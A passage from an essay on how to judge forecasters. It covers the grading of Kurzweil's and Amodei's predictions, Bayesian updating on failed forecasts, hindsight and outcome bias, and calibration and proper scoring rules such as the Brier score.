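Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built early reading machines and speech recognition software, should be easier to grade, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86%, correct or "essentially correct." He still cited that figure in an interview seven years later (Fortune, 2017). In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu compared the records of several futurists and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

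Stuart Armstrong organised two gradings that fall in between. He published the instructions for the first in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013) and the outcome in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013). In 2020 he repeated it with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the technology news site Slashdot reported the figures.

| | Kurzweil | Armstrong, for 2009 | Armstrong, for 2019 | Luu |
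|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 147 from the 1999 book | 172 from the same book | 105 from the same book | 59 from a Wikipedia list, with dates from 1985 to 2019 |
| Judges | Kurzweil | 9 volunteers | 34 volunteers | Luu |
| Partly true | "Partially correct," outside the 86% | "Weakly true" or "weakly false" | "Weakly true" or "weakly false" | False |
| Late | "Essentially correct" if only a year or two away | True if it happened by 2011 | No extra time | False |
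| Unclear wording | Any reading he finds reasonable | What a reader in 1999 would have expected | The volunteer's own reading | Usually left out |
| Result | 78% correct, 8% essentially correct, 12% partially correct, 2% wrong | 27% true, 15% weakly true, 11% undecided, 14% weakly false, 32% false | 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false, 52% false | 7% true |

Armstrong's percentages are shares of all the marks that the volunteers gave, which came to 531 for 2009 and 3,078 for 2019.

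Three of the predictions for 2009 show how the rules work. The first is that cables "are disappearing," with mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard all using short-range wireless. Kurzweil marks this correct and points out that he didn't say the cables would be gone. A reader in 1999 would probably have expected a desk with few cables. By 2011 wireless mice and headsets were common but nearly all displays still had a cable, so under Armstrong's rule the prediction is somewhere between true and false. Armstrong called it weakly true. Luu marks it false, adding that cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

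Kurzweil also predicted that by the end of 2009 a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. The fastest computer at that time managed about a tenth of that speed. Kurzweil calls the prediction essentially correct because IBM was already building a machine that fast, due to start work in 2012. The prediction was false by Luu's rule as soon as 2009 ended. It is also false by Armstrong's rule, which allows two extra years, because the fastest computer had reached about half the predicted speed by the end of 2011.

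The third prediction was that people would create most text by dictating to speech recognition software, which would be far more accurate than human transcribers. In 2009 nearly everyone typed. Kurzweil marked the prediction "partially correct" because a dictation app for the iPhone became popular that December, though he concedes that most text wasn't dictated. Armstrong marked it false, and it is also false under Luu's rule. Kurzweil's generous label doesn't add to his 86%, but it helps explain why he counts only three of his 147 predictions as wrong.

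Lateness accounts for little of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers. If he gave himself no credit for late events, his score would fall only from 86% to 78%, and Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two extra years. Most of the difference comes from how he interprets ordinary words. He predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, and he marks this correct partly because one company sold jackets with hidden pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he defends this by counting each processor core as a separate computer.

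A forecaster's score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. Armstrong's list counts "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" separately from the remark that local roads are still mostly conventional, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A grader who treated them as a single prediction would have recorded one failure.

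Luu's and the volunteers' scores are closer than they first appear. If only a plain "true" counts, the volunteers' figures drop to 27% for 2009 and 12% for 2019, and Luu's list covers both years. His score is lower partly because he counts a prediction as wrong if any part of it is wrong. He also leaves out some predictions that were arguably right, such as a $1,000 computer that performs a trillion calculations per second, which he agrees was technically true but considers a meaningless measure. Including the arguable cases would give him 7 out of 62, or 11%.

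Luu sometimes grades predictions less literally than he seems to. Kurzweil predicted that people would use displays built into eyeglasses, and some did, but Luu marks this false because pilots were already wearing similar displays in 1999. Lack of novelty is a sensible reason to give no credit, but it doesn't make the prediction false.

He also objects to Armstrong's way of adding up marks. When he averaged the 2019 marks for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 predictions were rated "true." But averaging pulls scores towards the middle whenever the judges disagree. It also rated only 32 predictions, or 30%, "false," although 52% of the individual marks were "false."

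The volunteers' figures are probably the best of the four, since Kurzweil had a reputation to protect and Luu worked alone from other people's summaries. They are still rough. A second group of volunteers graded the 2009 predictions under nearly the same instructions and found 30% true or weakly true, compared with 42% in the first group. Disagreements this large may be normal. A panel of eight found that about 40% of the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast in 1967 had arrived by 2000. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, already knew the panel's result when he graded the same list, and he got 49%.

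Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because a specific prediction can fail in many ways. They may be right, but their volunteers graded no other forecaster under the same rules and were told not to mark down trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true. Their criticism of Kurzweil's own count is more convincing. They argue that someone who rates his predictions 86% correct when others rate them 42% correct is not learning much from his mistakes, so they advise paying more attention to his model of steady exponential growth in computing than to his personal judgement.

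### Ninety percent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing "essentially all of the code," although programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it.

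Amodei's prediction about code is much easier to check than most public predictions because it has a number and a deadline, September 10, 2025. But he didn't say whose code he meant, how to count it or how sure he was.

If he meant his own company, he may have been right, though perhaps slightly late. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, he said the prediction was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, but he was the only source for this. The answer also depends on whether one counts everything the AI writes, including scripts that engineers use once and throw away, or only the code that ends up in products.

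If he meant the leading AI laboratories in general, he was wrong. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. Google would have had to almost triple that share by September, and it reported no such increase that year.

If he meant all code, he was wrong by a wide margin. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions American programmers posted at the end of 2024 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The share was lower in the other countries they studied.

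AI Forecast Ledger lists the forecast as "Missed," which seems the right verdict on what Amodei said. He was speaking to a general audience about the effect of AI on jobs, and most people in the room would have taken "the code" to mean code everywhere. But his phrase "what we are finding," just before the prediction, gives some support to the narrower reading. He could have prevented the argument by adding, for example, that he was 80% confident that by September 10, AI would be writing at least 90% of the lines added to Anthropic's products, as counted by an outside auditor.

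### Clean records

An uncheckable prediction is weak evidence of whether its author understands the subject. Searle was doing philosophy, and an engineer may say that something "could" happen because she doesn't know when it will. But people who make such predictions can't claim credit for them later, because a statement that fits every outcome will match what happens whether or not they understand the subject.

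In practice, people often get credit for vague predictions, or at least avoid blame. John Naisbitt's 1982 bestseller *Megatrends* predicted that new information technologies would first take over old industrial tasks and then gradually give rise to new activities and products. Luu found most of Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score and gave him no percentage. Kurzweil dated his predictions, so critics can quote his 7% score against him. Experts who notice this have a good reason to stop giving dates.

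Graders can reduce the unfairness by reporting how many of a person's predictions they couldn't score, alongside the hits and misses. Armstrong's volunteers did something like this when they marked about a tenth of their verdicts on Kurzweil "cannot decide". The share would be far higher for *Megatrends*.

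## How much a failed prediction should count

Even when a prediction had clear resolution criteria and plainly failed, a critic still has to decide how much it should count against the forecaster. Premise 3 of the argument from failed predictions is that someone who understood the subject would have been much less likely to make the mistake. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, the larger that difference in likelihood is, the more the failure should lower our confidence that the forecaster understands the subject.

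Let U mean that the forecaster understands the subject, N that the forecaster doesn't, and F that the prediction failed. A vertical bar means "given." The theorem then gives two equations:

P(U | F) = P(U) × P(F | U) ÷ P(F)

P(N | F) = P(N) × P(F | N) ÷ P(F)

Dividing one by the other removes P(F), the overall chance of failure:

P(U | F) ÷ P(N | F) = [P(U) ÷ P(N)] × [P(F | U) ÷ P(F | N)]

So the odds that the forecaster understands the subject, after the failure, equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

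Suppose the critic knows nothing about the forecaster and starts at even odds. On a hard question, people who understand the subject might be wrong 60% of the time and everyone else 80% (the error rates here are invented). A failed prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.75, and the probability that the forecaster understands the subject falls from 50% to 43%. On an easy question, people who understand the subject might be wrong 5% of the time and everyone else 50%. The ratio is then 0.1, and the probability falls from 50% to 9%.

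| | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with understanding | 60% | 5% |
| Wrong, without understanding | 80% | 50% |
| Probability of understanding after a failure | 43% | 9% |
| Probability of understanding after a success | 67% | 66% |

On the hard question, a success moves the critic by 17 points and a failure by only 7.

The 1972 survey of computer scientists gives a rough way to apply the rule to Simon. It suggests that perhaps 27% of people who understood computers would have made roughly his mistake. Nobody surveyed people who didn't understand computers, but even if all of them would have agreed with Simon, the likelihood ratio would be 0.27. Someone who started at even odds that Simon understood computers would then drop to 21%. Even odds are too low for a founder of the field, though, and a critic who started out 95% sure would still be 84% sure in this worst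 case. If people who didn't understand computers were no more optimistic than the specialists, Simon's failed forecast is no evidence that he lacked understanding.

### Ten failures from one mistake

Critics usually cite several failures. If the failures are independent, meaning that for a given level of understanding one failure doesn't make the next more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten independent failures on the hard question have a combined ratio of 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056, which lowers the probability of understanding from 50% to about 5%.

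A forecaster's predictions are rarely independent, because many of them usually follow from the same few beliefs. Suppose that ten predictions rest on one assumption. All ten fail if it is wrong, and each independently has a 20% chance of failing even if it is right. People who understand the subject get the assumption wrong half the time, and everyone else gets it wrong three-quarters of the time. Any single prediction then fails 60% of the time for people who understand (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) and 80% of the time for the others (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2), as before. But the chance that all ten fail is about 50% for people who understand and 75% for the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore two-thirds, and ten failures lower the probability that the forecaster understands the subject to 40%. The first failure alone lowered it to 43%, so the other nine lowered it by only three more points.

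Dependence between predictions also inflates the count of successes. A reader commenting on *The General Factor Of Correctness* pointed out that if a group's members take their beliefs from a common source, there may be a 50% chance that all of them are right and a 50% chance that none are. Anyone counting hits or misses should therefore try to count the assumptions behind them.

It also takes a surprisingly long record to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time, and a critic wants to show that this beats a standard of 60%. By the usual conventions, the critic accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of independent predictions required is

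n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 181

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 180 predictions, someone who is right 60% of the time averages 108 hits and reaches 121 by luck only about once in forty tries. Someone who is right 70% of the time averages 126 and reaches 121 about four times in five. Updating by Bayes' theorem isn't much faster, since a forecaster who gets 70% right still needs about 136 predictions to move a critic from even odds to 95% confidence.

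Few public figures have made that many checkable predictions. Kurzweil nearly did in a single book, from which Armstrong lists 172 predictions for 2009, but many of them depend on the same belief about exponential growth in computing, so they aren't independent. A critic needs far less evidence when informed forecasters are much more likely to be right than uninformed ones. Two independent failures on the easy question would leave only a 1% chance that the forecaster understands it.

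### How sure the forecaster was

A forecaster who gives probabilities expects some failures. Suppose that people who understand a subject are also well calibrated, so that predictions they make with 90% confidence fail 10% of the time. Suppose too that people who don't understand it are wrong half the time, however confident they sound. Starting from even odds, one failure then has these effects:

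| Stated confidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 70% | 0.6 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 2% |

So a single failure can be strong evidence that a forecaster lacks understanding if the forecaster was nearly certain. The last row overstates the evidence against experts who understand their subject but are overconfident. If predictions that such experts call 99% certain actually fail 10% of the time, one failure leaves a 17% probability that the forecaster understands the subject. Words like Hinton's "completely obvious" are even harder to count against a forecaster, particularly when the speaker doubles the deadline a moment later.

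Another reader of Alexander's essay offered a good test case: whether there is a continent around the South Pole. Aristotle thought there might be one, but in 1814 the navigator Matthew Flinders wrote that there was "no probability" of it. Aristotle was right but had little evidence, whereas by Flinders's time explorers had sailed further and further south without finding land. Someone else in the discussion suggested starting from a 70% chance of open sea, because water covers about 70% of the earth, and raising it with each voyage that found no land. On that reasoning it was reasonable for Flinders to bet against a continent, and his failed prediction shows little about his grasp of geography. His near certainty is harder to excuse, because ships had not yet explored most of the area.

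A prediction can count heavily against a forecaster even before its deadline. Almost nobody who understands physics would predict a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in. The likelihood ratio is close to zero as soon as someone makes that prediction, and seeing whether the machine works would add very little. This is true only if the prediction contradicts something that people had good reason to regard as settled at the time. Simon's 1965 forecast contradicted the opinions of some well-informed people, but no known fact.

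### Judging after the event

To use the rule, a critic has to estimate how many informed people would have got the question wrong. Critics usually know the answer by then, which may distort their estimate.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave Israeli students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Four other groups read the same description with a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as fact, each group a different one, so three of the four read a false report. Students given no report put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a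 Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those given no report.

Fischhoff ran six versions of an experiment in which people judged the likelihood of four possible outcomes. In all 24 cases, people thought an outcome more likely if they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British won gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution from their defeats. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

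Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found the effect and two others, from 2024 and 2025, that did not. The size of the bias is uncertain, but even a moderate bias would matter. Suppose hindsight makes a critic double their estimate of the odds that an informed person would have got the hard question right. The critic will think that informed people get it wrong 43% of the time instead of 60%. One failure will then lower the critic's estimate of the probability that the forecaster understands the subject to 35% instead of 43%.

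People judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly how risky it was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man whose heart condition kept him from working. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across 140 such pairs, they rated the decision with the good outcome higher in 44%, the one with the bad outcome higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest.

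Every student saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier ratings, which probably made the effect look smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. Ratings of the two versions differed by 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large gap. The gap was still substantial (0.64) among people who said the outcome shouldn't count.

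Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. This is why governments investigate space shuttle accidents. Outsiders judging a forecaster are often in that position. But if the forecaster has published their reasoning and the critic can follow it, that reasoning is better evidence than the outcome, and the failed prediction should count for less.

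### Lucky streaks and bold calls

The calculations so far assume that the critic chose a forecaster before looking at the record. But people usually hear of a forecaster because of a strikingly right or wrong prediction.

If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right, since each person's chance is 1 in 1,024. That person will look gifted to anyone who doesn't see the other guessers. *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, a piece on the journalist Dan Gardner's website, applies this reasoning to the octopus who picked the winners of eight football matches in a row around the 2010 World Cup. The chance of calling eight tosses correctly is 1 in 256, and millions of people were making predictions about the tournament.

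A swindler can produce such a record deliberately. One of Alexander's readers describes a version in which the swindler tells 500 people that a stock will rise and another 500 that it will fall, then drops the group that got the wrong prediction and splits the other group in two for the next round. After several rounds, a handful of people have seen only correct predictions, and the swindler asks them for money.

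A spectacular correct prediction may be weak evidence of skill because it may be due to luck. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that it can even be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one, while a forecaster who overreacts to a hunch does so often. Suppose that in every hundred predictions, a careful forecaster makes two extreme ones, of which one comes true, and a reckless forecaster makes thirty, of which three come true. If the two types are equally common and a listener knows only that someone correctly predicted one particular extreme event, the chance that the forecaster is careful falls from 50% to 25%. A listener who also knew about the misses would conclude the opposite, because the careful forecaster's extreme predictions come true half the time and the reckless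 one's only a tenth of the time.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. In *That guy who called the big one?*, Keohane (2011) explains that about 50 economists in the survey forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment every six months, and that Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at calling these outcomes were worse forecasters overall. According to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the economist who called six of them, more than anyone else, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

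Their best-known example is Sung Won Sohn, then the head of a financial company. Sohn visited a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans, concluded that people must have money to spend, and raised his inflation forecast. He was right when most economists weren't, and he ranked first in the survey. In the previous two rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A critic on Daily Speculations, a website about financial markets, objects that three years of data is very little and that the result is partly built in, because anyone who often strays far from the average will have large errors. He quotes a correlation of 0.53 between the measure of extreme forecasting and average error. His point about the data is fair. His second objection is weaker, because Denrell and Fang set out to show roughly this, that people who make many extreme forecasts have some successes that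 become famous and many failures that are forgotten. A better objection is that the study's threshold for "extreme" was low. If the average forecast for inflation was 2%, an outcome of 2.4% counted as extreme. The study therefore doesn't show that someone who foresees a financial crash or a new industry is probably a poor judge, though Denrell has said that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all."

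The economist Nouriel Roubini fits the pattern to some extent. In 2006 he warned of a housing bust and a nasty recession, and his reputation soared when they arrived. According to Keohane, Roubini then predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year just under $80. He also predicted that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. These misses are good evidence that he couldn't forecast prices, but much weaker evidence that he had been lucky about housing. He may have understood housing better than most economists did.

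Judging forecasters only on crises favours pessimists, whatever they know. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster makes the best possible prediction each time. Another, the "extremist," has the same information but always adds 2.5 to that prediction, a large exaggeration, since most outcomes lie between −2 and 2. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's average error is lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. A critic of Roubini, for example, should collect every crash he predicted and count how many occurred.

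### Why forecasters exaggerate

Forecasters may also say something bolder than they believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse this in *The strategy of professional forecasting* with a model in which every forecaster knows the public expectation and has some private information. If the public expects growth of 2%, one forecaster's private information points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%.

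Suppose that many forecasters are competing and only the closest wins a prize, which is shared in a tie. Most rivals' forecasts will be near 2%. If the forecaster moves a little further from them, the chance of being right barely falls, but noticeably fewer people would share the prize. When everyone reasons this way, the forecaster in the model announces about 3.24%.

Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. If readers assume that forecasts are honest, they can infer from a forecast of 3% that the forecaster's private information pointed to 4%. They will later compare that 4% with what happened. The forecaster actually expects 3%, so he or she announces 2.5% to make readers think that the private information pointed to 3%. Readers who realize this will stop trusting the exact figure. Ottaviani and Sørensen also expect forecasters who know that they are good to exaggerate, because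 well-informed people have more reason to depart from the consensus and others will try to look like them. In *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) combine the contest with the concern for reputation and find that forecasters are honest only if these two effects balance exactly.

Forecasts about new technologies are probably more like the contest, because journalists and investors pay most attention to whoever sounds boldest. If so, both people who understand a technology and people who don't will exaggerate, and a failed bold forecast will be weaker evidence that the forecaster lacks understanding. If 90% of each group's public predictions failed, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a failure would be no evidence either way.

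These incentives also affect how to read Denrell and Fang's results. Denrell says they chose the *Journal*'s survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. Ottaviani and Sørensen use the same survey as an example of a contest whose winner usually gets an article in the newspaper. Some of the economists who made many extreme forecasts may have had sound judgement but wanted the publicity.

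### Two lists from 2026

AI Forecast Ledger, one of the websites that now collect AI forecasts, logs what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. On September 4, 2026, it had 11 forecasts, 5 of them settled. Yudkowsky's forecast about the mathematical olympiad was the only hit. The misses were Hinton's on radiologists, Amodei's on code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site publishes its grading rule and evidence for each forecast and has two AI models check the verdicts independently.

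The reported success rate of 20% is based on only five settled forecasts. Even if these were a random sample of all AI forecasts, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. They are far from random, since predictions usually get attention by being extreme. The deadlines also skew the figure, because forecasters who expect fast progress set early deadlines, so their failures are counted first. All five settled forecasts were due by the end of 2025, while those still open include Demis Hassabis's forecast that human-level AI is five to ten years away.

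The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) can't provide a success rate, because it marks each prediction as either "closed (falsified)" or "open" and has no label for one that came true. Its 18 entries from 1958 to 2017 all concern things that AI would achieve, and 17 of them are closed. These entries can't show whether sceptics did any better, because none of them records a sceptic predicting that something wouldn't happen.

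Several of the closed entries are doubtful. One has Minsky promising average human intelligence in "three to eight years," which he denied saying. In another, from 1965, I. J. Good called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before 2000, but one outcome can't refute a probability only somewhat above 50%. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second "either now or in the near future," and the archive gives this a deadline of 2021. Mark Zuckerberg's entry begins "One of our goals," so it states an aim rather than a prediction.

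Both lists establish that brilliant people have made confident predictions about AI that turned out badly wrong, which is worth knowing if someone argues that a Turing Award winner couldn't be mistaken. But neither list gives the total number of predictions from which its failures came, so readers can't use them to work out how often such people are wrong or whether they do worse than anyone else. Yudkowsky, whose record people dispute at length, made the only correct prediction in one list and two of the failed ones in the other.

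Leaving an expert's successes off a list of failures can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a list contains ten independent failures by one expert, all on questions as hard as the one at the start of this section. Taken alone, they lower the probability that the expert understands the subject from 50% to about 5%. If the expert also made five correct predictions of the same difficulty, each one doubles the odds, and the probability rises to 64%. That record is 5 right out of 15, or 33%, which is closer to the 40% that people with understanding achieve on such questions than to the 20% that others do.

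Warning readers that a list is selective may not help much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021), Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues showed people successful companies whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, then asked them to bet on a new company. The examples swayed participants' bets even though participants acknowledged the bias.

A complete list is better, but it still needs a strict grader. In 1997 Andy Hines and two colleagues published 107 forecasts for the year 2025. About twelve years later, in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines graded all of them, so that readers could see the failures next to the successes. One forecast was that each person in advanced nations would use a third less energy than in 1990. Hines marked it "On track," even though he wrote that on present trends it would not happen by 2025.

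## Calibration and what it can hide

The figures for how much a confident failure should count are based on the assumption that people who understand a subject are also well calibrated, so that about 90% of the things they call 90% likely happen. But experts are often far too sure of themselves. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated while knowing very little. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day will be well calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, that forecast is always 30%, which doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

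That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. An expert can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated.

### Three forecasters, 200 questions

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that reflects both abilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

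Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks an event is 70% likely and announces the probability q. Her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.7. Without the squares it would be 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, which is lowest when q is 1, so she would do best by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

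The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty for a forecast of 90% is 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 100%, the penalty is zero if the event happens and infinite if it doesn't.

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Sort the N forecasts into groups by stated probability. In group k there are nₖ forecasts, the stated probability is pₖ, and a fraction fₖ of the events happened. Over all the questions, a fraction b happened. Then:

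Brier score = Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² ÷ N − Σ nₖ(fₖ − b)² ÷ N + b(1 − b)

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures discrimination, which is how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on the questions.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability of the same 200 events, of which 60 happen. A says 30% every time. B says 90% for 50 events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other 150, of which 15 happen. C divides the events into the same two groups as B, but says 100% for the first group and 0% for the second.

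| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.61 | 0.33 | Infinite |

A is as well calibrated as B and better calibrated than C, but its Brier score is much worse than either of theirs. C's Brier score is nearly as good as B's.

The third term makes it misleading to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. A forecaster who always says 5% about events that happen 5% of the time scores 0.0475, about half of B's score, despite showing no discrimination.

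### Overconfidence without ignorance

C called 50 events certain, and 5 of them didn't happen. C also called 150 events impossible, and 15 of them happened. A critic could make C's record look terrible by listing only these 20 false certainties. No one could compile such a list for A, who knew only the base rate and never claimed to be certain.

A listener who has seen C's record can also correct C's forecasts by reading "100%" as 90% and "0%" as 10%, which gives B's forecasts. Dawid describes this kind of correction as a common suggestion. If it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, the listener treats the next 30% as 20%. No such correction turns A's forecasts into B's, because A's contain no information about which events are more likely. This is why Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, locate expertise in how a forecaster sorts events into groups rather than in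 the probabilities assigned to those groups. Their example is a place where rain usually lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can separate days that follow one day of rain from days that follow two. It will rain more often on days in the first group, even if the forecaster assigns the wrong probabilities to both.

Forecasters can also be underconfident. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who gives a 75% chance of rain before each wet day and 25% before each dry one distinguishes the two perfectly, but her forecasts are much too cautious. Her Brier score is 0.0625, which is better than the 0.25 scored by someone who says 50% every day and is perfectly calibrated.

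Overconfidence doesn't show that an expert lacks understanding. A sensible listener could have treated Hinton's "completely obvious" forecast about radiologists as only "likely" and still learned something from it. But knowing how far to lower the confidence takes a record of earlier forecasts, which Hinton and most other experts on new technologies don't have.

Overconfidence does matter in itself when people act on the stated probabilities. Suppose a client can pay $1 for complete protection against an event that would otherwise cost $20, so protection is worth buying whenever the event's probability is above 5%. The clients of A and B buy it on all 200 questions and spend $200. C's client buys it on 50 questions and skips the 150 where C called the event impossible. Fifteen of those events happen, at $20 each, which brings the client's total to $350. Although C knows as much as B, C's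 client would have spent $150 less by following A's forecasts.

If the event cost only $2, protection would be worth buying when the chance of the event was above 50%. A's client would never buy it and would lose $120, while the clients of B and C would each lose $80. C's overconfidence is harmless when a decision depends on whether something is more likely than not, but dangerous when the decision depends on whether a small risk is 10% or zero.

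Foster and Hart (2026) prove a general version of this in *Proper Calibeating*. Any decision that depends on a forecast defines its own proper score, and the calibration error in that score is exactly what people lose by acting on the forecasts as stated. In the first example, that is C's extra $150. They also prove that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every other bounded proper score, which excludes the logarithmic score. But two proper scores can rank two perfectly calibrated forecasters differently on discrimination.

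The logarithmic score gives C an infinite penalty for saying 100% and 0%, which makes C worse than useless by that measure. If C had said 99% and 1%, the score would have been 0.47, still better than A's 0.61. At 99.8% and 0.2%, it would have been 0.62, slightly worse than A's. The infinite penalty makes sense if people intend the numbers as probabilities, since by Bayes' theorem no evidence can move someone who starts at 100%. If Flinders had literally meant that there was "no probability" of a southern continent, he would have had to deny that Antarctica existed even after landing on it. But few people who say "certainly" mean it so literally, so an infinite penalty for a figure of speech is a poor guide to what they know.

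Overconfidence can also be large enough to outweigh everything else in a forecaster's score. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Tetlock's figures for ten-year forecasts by two groups of experts between 1985 and 2005. "Boomsters" gave 65% to rosy scenarios, of which 15% happened, and "doomsters" gave 70% to bleak ones, of which 12% happened. If every expert had given exactly their group's figure each time, the Brier scores on these questions would have been about 0.38 and 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% to everything. The figures cover only the scenarios each group favoured, so they don't show whether these experts could discriminate, but they do show that nobody should have used the stated probabilities as given.

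### How to pass without knowing anything

Calibration alone may not separate an informed forecaster from an uninformed one. Economists and statisticians have studied for decades whether a tougher test on outcomes could do so, and their first answers were discouraging.

In Dawid's calibration test, an examiner takes all the days on which the forecaster gave about a 30% chance of rain, checks whether it rained on about 30% of them, and does the same for every other probability. Dawid proved that someone whose forecasts follow a consistent set of probabilities, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of passing in the long run. This holds even if the examiner checks only some of the days, as long as the examiner picks each day before seeing its weather. If the forecaster's probabilities are the true ones, she really will pass. Dawid found the result awkward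 because forecasters whose probabilities are wrong must also be certain of passing, and no realistic person would be.

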